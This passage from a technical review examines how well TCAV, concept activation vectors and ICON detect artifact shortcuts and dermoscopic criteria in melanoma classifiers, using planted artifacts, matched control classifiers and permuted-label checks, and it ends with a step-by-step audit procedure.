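In the first test, the researchers looked for the lens in the network trained without it, using nine versions of the test set in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A network can't have learned to rely on an artifact that was missing from its training images, so they took the correct importance to be zero at the last two layers. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in every version. The share given by the probe rose with the correlation and reached 12%. The shares given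 by both kinds of CAV stayed high and varied without a clear trend.

The second test used the network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas and looked for a timestamp, which had not appeared in any network's training images. The researchers pasted the timestamp only into images that already had the lens, which raised the correlation between the two artifacts from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON again gave less than 1%, and pattern CAVs gave about 9%. Classic CAVs ranged from 0.5% to 11% across versions of the test set.

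The values for the probe and the CAVs did not stay near zero even before the scores were converted to shares, so the conversion is not the only cause of the false positives.

### Why the CAV scores were high from the start

The make-up of the concept sets can explain why the CAV scores did not simply rise with the correlation. Every image with the lens was a melanoma, even in the version with the lowest correlation. If melanomas make up 18% of the collection, the simplified model gives these pattern CAVs, with L for the part that the lens adds:

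| Melanomas with the lens | Correlation of lens and melanoma | Melanomas among images without the lens | Pattern CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 16% | L + 0.84D |
| 90% | 0.94 | 2% | L + 0.98D |

The correlation triples, but the coefficient of D hardly changes. That coefficient is already 0.84 in the first version, so even there a classifier that ignores the lens would be sensitive to the "lens" CAV. The timestamp CAV is confounded with both melanoma and the lens, because every image with a timestamp is a melanoma and has the lens. An analyst can't judge this confound from the correlation coefficient alone, and should also compare the shares of melanomas in the two sets.

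The researchers inserted the artifacts, but each test image appeared only once, either with the lens or without it, so there were no paired copies. The results are therefore strong evidence against CAVs computed from unbalanced sets, but they do not show how CAVs from paired copies would have performed.

The comparison used the last hidden layer and the logits, which may also have raised the CAV scores. With an affine head, a single CAV gives an I of 1 for every concept, whether the network uses it or not, so each of the 18 variables would get a share of 5.6%. The reported shares differ from this, so some step in the calculation must have produced intermediate values, perhaps averaging over several CAVs or using probabilities for several classes. The methods section does not specify which class or images were used for the TCAV scores. Repeating the comparison at a middle layer would show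 how much of the problem comes from the choice of layers.

A network trained on images without black rings could still respond to one, for example because the ring darkens the image and so changes the logits. A high TCAV score would then be partly right. ICON's low values for the clean network are evidence against a large response, at least where the correlation with melanoma was only 0.30, but inserting the lens and recording the change in each logit would have settled the question.

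### What ICON measures

ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It first uses partial least squares to find a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts this pair from the data and finds the next one, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%.

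For each pair, ICON then divides the explained variance among the concepts. It adds them to a regression one at a time, starting with the largest weight in the pair, and credits each concept only with the variance it explains beyond the concepts before it. Suppose the diagnosis alone explains 40% of the variance in a weighted sum of activations, the lens alone explains 30%, and together they explain 45%. ICON credits the diagnosis with 40% and the lens with 5% if the diagnosis has the larger weight, but credits the lens with 30% and the diagnosis with 15% if the lens does.

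This rule reduces false positives, but it can also hide a shortcut. When an artifact and melanoma nearly always occur together, most of the variance they explain is shared, and the rule assigns all of it to whichever ranks first. A network that relies on the lens could then appear to rely on the diagnosis. The study's sensitivity test did not cover this case, because it examined all ten networks on a test set where the correlation between the lens and melanoma was only 0.30. ICON worked well on that set, with the lens's share at the logits rising from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the network trained with the most lenses.

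ICON also reports the share of variance that none of the listed concepts explains. This share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer in both the clean network and the one trained with 40%. At the logits, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the other. The unexplained variance can come from artifacts missing from the list, real features of the lesion, or concepts that the network represents non-linearly, and ICON can't separate these sources.

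Following a concept through the layers can help separate information that can be read from a network from information the network uses. The lens explained part of the variance in the early layers of both networks because it was visible in the test images. Its share disappeared about four layers before the output in the clean network, but remained large up to the logits in the network trained with 40%. Still, ICON is based on associations, and Rane and colleagues recommend testing the concepts it identifies in other ways.

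### What a positive or a negative result justifies

A high or low TCAV score from found images justifies a closer look at the artifact, but the classifier may not be responding to it, because the CAV may point towards the diagnosis. A consistent score from a CAV based on paired copies is much better evidence that the output responds to the artifact itself. The response may still be too small to change a diagnosis, as the ResNet-18 result for plasters illustrates.

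A score near 0.5 is not enough evidence to declare a classifier free of a shortcut, even if the CAV detects the artifact perfectly. The VGG-16 network with a TCAV distance of 0.14 lost most of its accuracy when timestamps appeared. The result also covers only the artifact tested. Pahde and colleagues found groups of features for hair, a bluish tint and reddened skin in their ISIC classifiers, and an analyst with concept sets for only rulers and plasters would have missed them.

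In either case, the next step is to add the artifact to test images and measure the change in the melanoma logit. The images should include both melanomas and benign lesions, and the artifact should be placed outside the lesion so that it doesn't cover anything relevant. The analyst can then report the average change and the number of diagnoses that change at the threshold used in practice, separately for melanomas and benign lesions. An average over all images could hide a few melanomas that the classifier labels as naevi when a plaster is added.

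Inserting a plain grey line of the same size and position as an ink line helps show whether the classifier is responding to ink specifically. Suppose the ink line raises the melanoma logit by 1.5 on average and the grey line raises it by 1.2. Most of the effect would then come from having any line beside the lesion. The classifier would still be unsafe on marked skin, but removing ink from its training images might not help much. If the grey line raised the logit by only 0.1, the classifier would be responding to something specific to ink.

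The analyst should also remove natural artifacts, either by cropping out the ruler or ink or by painting over it with matching skin. Cropping changes the scale and framing, so images without artifacts need the same crop for comparison. If removing natural ink lowers the logit about as much as adding ink raises it, the inserted ink was probably realistic. If only the inserted ink has an effect, the classifier may be responding to the editing.

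## Checking the test on classifiers with a known target

No one knows in advance what a melanoma classifier uses, so its TCAV scores can't be checked against a known answer. An analyst can instead check TCAV on a classifier trained for a simpler task. If a classifier has learned only to tell images with a pigment network from images without one, TCAV should rank pigment network above the other six checklist criteria. If it ranks another criterion first, it has made an error that would have gone unnoticed in a melanoma classifier.

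For a second kind of check, the analyst shuffles the diagnoses among the training images before training the classifier. The TCAV scores of this permuted-label classifier show the scores the test produces when there is no melanoma signal to learn.

### Earlier tests with planted signals

Most known-answer tests have used signals that researchers can add to an image, such as the captions of Kim and colleagues or the artifacts pasted into melanoma images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to estimate age group from hand X-rays, after planting a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of the youngest group. They counted a classifier as relying on the signal only if adding it to images from other groups made the classifier assign more than 85% of them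 to the youngest group.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble detecting the blur. It gave no false alarms for classifiers that did not rely on the signals. However, when the planted signal was missing from the list of concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts were much the same as for an unaffected classifier. A test of the seven checklist criteria may likewise not reveal that a melanoma classifier relies on something else.

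The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Among people who knew it might rely on a planted signal, those who saw TCAV results for a classifier that did rely on one gave it a median rating of 2 out of 5, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. TCAV was the only method that led people to reject the classifier.

A planted signal can also test the sensitivities for individual images. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* describes a classifier for lymph node tissue, trained on images in which cancerous tissue had increased contrast. The researchers then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and compared the change in the prediction with TCAV's sensitivity. The rank correlation was −0.09, so the sensitivities did not indicate which images were most affected. Taking a full step along the CAV gave a correlation of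 0.85.

Dermoscopic criteria are much harder to plant in images than tags or contrast. Another option is to keep the same images and change what the classifier has to predict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) did this for heat maps, using images that contained both a digit and another shape. One network learned to predict the digit and another the shape, so correct heat maps for the two networks should highlight different parts of the same image. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar idea to dermoscopic criteria. As far as they knew, no one had tested concept explanations of skin lesion classifiers this way.

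### Training a classifier on one criterion

The images came from ISIC 2020, which has no expert labels for the criteria. Rahman and colleagues used a model trained on Derm7pt (model A) to predict a value between 0 and 1 for each criterion in each image. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. Model B, trained separately on the same Derm7pt images, served as a check.

To build a control for pigment network, the researchers took images from the highest and lowest quarters of model A's values. They went through the high images in random order and paired each with the unused low image of the same diagnosis that was closest on the other six criteria, measured in standard deviations. They discarded pairs that were too far apart. They did the same for vessels and blotches. For regression structures, which model A rarely predicted, the high group was all images with a value of at least 0.5.

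In the resulting pairs, the chosen criterion differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations, and no other criterion differed by more than 0.158. For each criterion, the researchers trained three ResNet-50 networks with different random seeds and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to tell the high images from the low ones. All 16 classifiers performed well on test images, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.909 to 0.998.

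The controls learned something slightly different from the checklist criteria. Model A's scale gives a typical pigment network 0.5 and an atypical one 1. For pigment network, the low group had values of 0.180 or less and the high group had values of 0.636 or more, so a classifier could do well by detecting any pigment network, even a typical one. For blotches, the high group started at 0.232, below the value for a regular blotch, so some of its images may show no blotch that an expert would mark.

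The training labels also do not show exactly which features a control uses. A vessel control might respond to a reddish tint that occurs with vessels but that model A does not measure. Matching makes a control less likely to rely on the other six criteria, but it cannot balance features that have no labels.

### The TCAV runs and the pass rule

Rahman and colleagues ran TCAV at two layers of each control, one in the middle and one at the end. For each criterion they used two kinds of concept set. The first kind had 100 images drawn from the 10% of training images with the highest pseudo-labels, and the second was built the same way from benign images only. They fitted 20 CAVs per concept with logistic regression, drawing new concept and random images each time. They computed the scores on 166 melanomas and on 166 benign lesions.

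The eight settings were the combinations of two layers, two kinds of concept set and two groups of test images. A control succeeded in a setting if its target had the highest mean TCAV score of the seven criteria and that score differed significantly from the scores for random CAVs. To pass, a control had to succeed in at least six settings, and therefore in at least two of the four at each layer. TCAV passed on a criterion only if at least three of its four controls passed.

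TCAV passed 11 of the 16 matched controls:

| Criterion | ResNet-50 controls passed | ViT-B/16 controls passed | Result for the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | Pass |
| Vessels | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | Pass |
| Regression structures | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | Pass |
| Blotches | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | Fail |

This is much better than guessing. A method that picked one of the seven criteria at random would be right in about 14% of settings. Even if it made the same choice in all eight settings, it would pass only about two of the 16 controls. But the results differed sharply between architectures, with 11 of 12 passes for ResNet-50 and none of four for the vision transformer. The passes for pigment network, vessels and regression structures therefore give an analyst little reason to trust the test on a vision transformer.

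The rule also ignores the scores for the other criteria. Suppose a pigment network control has a TCAV score of 1 for pigment network, 0.95 for vessels and 0.9 for streaks. It passes, although two of its high scores may be false positives. If a melanoma classifier had the same scores, an analyst would probably interpret all three as evidence that it uses those criteria.

### Why the vision transformers may have failed

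Rahman and colleagues attribute part of TCAV's weak performance to the affine heads of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, which force every run at the last layer to score 0 or 1. This cannot explain the failures on the vision transformers, which have a non-linear step after the last block. ResNet-50 controls also passed despite the affine head. At an affine head, the cosine the researchers used to break ties provides information that the TCAV scores discard.

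The way the researchers pooled the activations may be a better explanation. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches and computes a list of activations, called a token, for each one. It also has a class token that collects information from the patches. In the standard version of the network, the logit depends only on the class token after the last block, so changing the patch tokens at that point has no effect on the logit.

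The researchers averaged all 197 tokens before fitting the CAV, so the class token made up only about 0.5% of the average. The CAV therefore mostly describes how the patch tokens change when the criterion is present, but the sensitivity depends on how the class token affects the logit. If the criterion has a different direction in the class token, the sensitivity may have the wrong sign. Because a control needs at least two successes at each layer to pass, this problem could make all four transformers fail even if TCAV worked perfectly at the middle layer. Fitting the CAV to the class token alone would test this explanation.

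### Captum's default settings

Because many analysts would use existing software instead of writing their own test, Rahman and colleagues also tried the TCAV class in Captum 0.9.0, a free library of explanation methods. They tested only the last layer, which left four settings, and required success in three of them. Captum passed none of the three matched controls they tried, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1.

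Captum differs from the researchers' version in several ways, and the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Captum fits its CAVs to every activation at every position, while the researchers' version averages over positions. Captum also fits a different linear classifier, and the runs did not include a middle layer. Many scores are 0 or 1, so ties are common, and Captum provides no cosine to break them. The researchers broke ties by the order of the concepts in their list, which is arbitrary.

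These checks also revealed a fault in the accuracy that Captum 0.9.0 reports for a CAV. The reported accuracy averaged 0.500 across 2,080 CAVs, and it was 0.5 even for two sets that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. The fault did not affect the CAVs or the TCAV scores, but it made the accuracy useless for checking whether a layer represents a criterion. Captum's current code corrects the fault.

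Captum saves its CAVs to disk and reuses them when the model identifier, concepts and layer match. The default identifier is the same for every model, so an analyst who tests 16 controls in one folder without changing it could apply one control's CAVs to all the others. Captum's documentation defines its "magnitude" score as the positive sensitivities' share of the total, which would lie between 0 and 1, but the code returns the mean sensitivity, which can be negative.

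### A control that was itself confounded

Before using matched controls, the researchers tried unpaired ones for blotches and blue-white veil, which contrasted the highest and lowest quarters of model A's values. The two veil groups differed much more in vessels and pigment network than in veil, because a clear veil is rare in ISIC 2020. The median pseudo-label for veil was 0.0004, and only 41 of 33,126 images reached 0.5.

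When Rahman and colleagues turned up the veil setting on their image generator, the logit of the "veil" control classifier rose by only 1.2. The vessel and blotch settings each raised it by 4.9, so the classifier had apparently learned to detect other things. Under the rule set beforehand, this counted as a failure of the generated images, because testing with them did not identify veil as the target.

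TCAV passed the same control in six of eight settings. Its concept set for veil came from the same pseudo-labels as the control's training labels, so the CAV and the classifier had the same confounds. A rough calculation shows how little veil this pass may have required. Write B, V and N for the directions of veil, vessels and pigment network, each scaled to one standard deviation. The quartile groups differ by

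0.33B + 1.22V − 1.12N.

Suppose that these directions are at right angles and have equal length, and that both the CAV and the classifier's weights follow this difference. The sensitivity is then proportional to

0.33² + 1.22² + 1.12² = 0.11 + 1.49 + 1.25 = 2.85.

Veil contributes only 0.11 of the 2.85, or about 4%. The exact share will differ for the real concept set, which contrasts the highest tenth with random images, but TCAV could clearly give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

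The matched controls reduce this circularity but do not remove it. Their training pairs are balanced, but both the training labels and the concept sets still came from model A. If model A tends to give dark lesions a high value for blotches, the control may learn darkness and the blotch CAV may point towards darkness, so TCAV would pass. The researchers also ran TCAV with concept sets based on Derm7pt's expert labels, which are less prone to this problem, but they did not include those runs in the pass rule.

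### Classifiers with nothing to learn

Shuffled labels were used earlier to check heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Some heat maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image, although the networks did no better than chance on new images.

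Rahman and colleagues required the largest effect in a permuted-label classifier to be less than 0.25 times the median of the largest effects in the melanoma classifiers. For TCAV, an effect is the difference between a criterion's mean score and the mean score of random CAVs. The ratio was 0.834, far above the limit, and was 0.65 at the middle layers and 0.90 at the last layers. The ratio for Captum was 0.889.

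TCAV scores for a classifier with no melanoma signal can look nearly as strong as those for a real melanoma classifier. This is partly because TCAV counts the signs of the directional derivatives and ignores their sizes, so even a classifier whose logit hardly changes can get a score of 1.

The limit was also very hard for TCAV to meet. If random CAVs score 0.5 on average, no effect can be larger than 0.5, so the limit is at most 0.125. With 20 runs that each score 0 or 1, a criterion can meet the limit only if 8 to 12 runs score 1. Even if every run were an independent coin flip, this would happen only 74% of the time for one criterion and 12% of the time for all seven in the same setting. TCAV's failure to meet the limit therefore shows that a large TCAV effect is weak evidence by itself, but not that TCAV responds to shuffled labels in some special way.

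The other methods appeared to do far better, with ratios of 0.023 for generated images and 0.025 for a regression on predicted criteria, because the permuted-label classifier's logits varied so little. Their standard deviation on real images was only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers, so almost any effect measured in logits would be small. After the researchers divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits, the ratios rose to 0.47 and 0.45, and both methods would have failed too.

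The training procedure probably explains why the logits varied so little. The researchers stopped training when performance stopped improving on validation images, which also had shuffled labels. A classifier trained this way may stay close to its starting point, while one that memorises its training images must give those images very different logits. An analyst could run the test on both kinds to see what results it gives for different sorts of meaningless classifier.

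A single permuted-label classifier is not enough to measure how much TCAV scores vary when there is no melanoma signal. The researchers later trained 17 more, and the standard deviations of their logits ranged from 0.05 to 1.97. Only 11 of the 18 would have met the original limit for generated images. The researchers did not run TCAV on the 17 new classifiers, so the variation in its scores is still unknown.

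In the test with generated images, 11 of the 18 permuted-label classifiers responded most to the blotch setting, perhaps because it changes the image so visibly. Under the rule for matched controls, four of the 18 would have passed as blotch controls and one as a pigment network control. TCAV's rule also depends on which criterion ranks first, so it may accept some permuted-label classifiers too.

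### Two other methods on the same controls

Rahman and colleagues ran the same check on two methods mentioned earlier: varying one setting of their image generator, and regressing the logits for real images on the average colour and the criteria predicted by model B. The profile correlations are rank correlations between classifiers. Those for TCAV and the regression were given earlier, and the other methods are added here.

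| Method | Matched controls passed, model A labels | Matched controls passed, model B labels | Profile correlation, same architecture, new seed | Profile correlation, different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 11 of 16 | Not tested | 0.318 | 0.072 |
| Captum's TCAV | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0.209 | 0.252 |
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.883 | 0.717 |
| Regression on predicted criteria | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.976 | 0.647 |

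A second set of controls used labels from model B and covered only pigment network, vessels and blotches. The researchers added it because the image generator had learned its settings from model A's values, so errors in those values could have helped the generator pass. The regression's 12 passes on this set are circular because model B supplied both the training labels and the predictors.

TCAV's low profile correlation does not contradict its success on most ResNet-50 controls, because each control has one target that should stand out from the other six criteria. A melanoma classifier may respond moderately to several criteria, and small errors can then change their order. Passing the controls therefore does not justify using TCAV scores to rank the criteria for a melanoma classifier.

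Both of the other methods have weaknesses that the controls did not expose. The generator's settings change more than one criterion, which nearly made this method fail for regression structures. Three of the four controls with model A labels passed in only three of the four groups of generated images, because the vessel setting had a slightly larger effect than the target in the fourth group. The difference between the target's effect and the largest other effect was close to zero for all four controls.

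The regression has trouble when criteria occur together, because it has to divide their shared effect between them. Matching removes most of the correlation between the target and the other criteria, so the controls are unusually easy for the regression. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, showed that correlated concepts can also mislead TCAV. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. When colour was unrelated to orientation, TCAV correctly gave colour no importance. When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, although changing a bar's colour did not change the network's predictions.

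The two methods that identified the target of all 16 controls disagreed about real melanoma classifiers. In the statistical regression, vessels had the largest coefficient for all six ISIC 2020 classifiers, and regression structures had a negative one. In the generated images, the vessel setting raised the melanoma logit by only 0.29 on average, while the setting for regression structures raised it by 2.17. The disagreement about vessels arose partly because the vessel setting also reduced other criteria that raise the logit. The researchers could not explain the disagreement about regression structures, where at least one method must be misleading.

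### How far the TCAV result extends

Rahman and colleagues treat the 16 controls as four units of evidence, one per criterion, because the four controls for each criterion share the same image pairs and differ only in architecture or random seed. TCAV has no result for matched controls on veil, streaks, or dots and globules.

The researchers also reduced every image to 128 by 128 pixels and then enlarged it to the classifiers' input size. Thin pigment lines and small dots may disappear at that resolution. Model B performed poorly on the finer distinctions, separating atypical from typical pigment networks in PH2 with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.58 (guessing gives 0.50). Classifiers trained on sharper images might use structures that these controls never learned.

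The TCAV results apply to CAVs from logistic regression on averaged activations. The researchers did not try pattern CAVs and acknowledge that these might behave differently. A pattern CAV could avoid the tilt that distractors cause, but it would not change the scores of 0 and 1 at an affine head or fix the problem with class tokens.

The researchers wrote each pass rule into their code before the run that tested it, so they could not adjust the rule to fit that run's results. But they designed the matched controls after their first rule had failed, and they did not register any rule with an outside body. They report both the failed rule and the later successes.

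### A procedure for an auditor

An auditor can adapt this design to a particular melanoma classifier. An auditor who sees the melanoma scores before choosing the controls and rules may be tempted to choose ones that support those scores.

1. **Fix the test and the pass rule.** The auditor writes down the layers, the CAV method, the number of runs and the concept sets. The rule should cover the other six criteria as well as the target, for example by limiting how many of them may differ significantly from random CAVs.

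2. **Use separate labels for the controls and the concept sets.** If a model's pseudo-labels define the controls, expert labels from another collection should define the concept sets. A pass then requires the two sources to agree about the criterion. When expert labels exist for only one collection, the auditor can divide its images between the two uses, although any habits of its experts will affect both.

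3. **Build matched pairs and check their balance.** The images in a pair should have the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six criteria. The auditor should measure the balance again with labels that played no part in the matching, and look at a sample of pairs to see whether the criterion is actually visible. A criterion with too few pairs is untestable, which is different from a failure of TCAV.

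4. **Train the controls like the melanoma classifier.** They should have the same architecture, image size and training procedure, with at least three random seeds per criterion. A control that cannot recognise its own target on new images is of no use.

5. **Check that each control ignores the other criteria.** The pairs for other criteria are useful here. A pigment network control should give similar logits to both images in a vessel pair, because those images differ in vessels but hardly in pigment network. If the logits differ consistently, the control has learned something besides its target.

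6. **Run TCAV on the controls.** The auditor should report the results separately for each criterion and layer. If the target ranks first at the middle layer but not at the last one, only the middle layer is suitable for the melanoma classifier. In Captum, each control needs its own model identifier.

7. **Run TCAV on permuted-label classifiers.** With R of them, the smallest possible tail probability is 1/(R + 1), so 18 can give no value below 0.053. Nineteen are enough to reach 0.05, and 99 to reach 0.01. The auditor should compare sensitivities divided by the standard deviation of each classifier's logits, as well as TCAV scores.

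8. **Test the melanoma classifier and several retrained copies.** The auditor then compares their results with those of the permuted-label classifiers, criterion by criterion.

The permuted-label classifiers also help us judge whether agreement between retrained copies is meaningful. Suppose irregular streaks raise the melanoma logit in all six copies. If streaks raised it in half of the permuted-label classifiers, six independent copies would all show a rise by chance only 1.6% of the time. If streaks raised it in 75% of them, perhaps because the streak images are darker, the figure would be 18%, and the agreement would be much less convincing.

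If TCAV fails the streak controls, the auditor can't tell from a low streak score whether the melanoma classifier uses streaks. The auditor can try another layer or CAV method, but should then test it on controls built from new image pairs. If many versions are tried on the same controls, one will eventually pass by chance.
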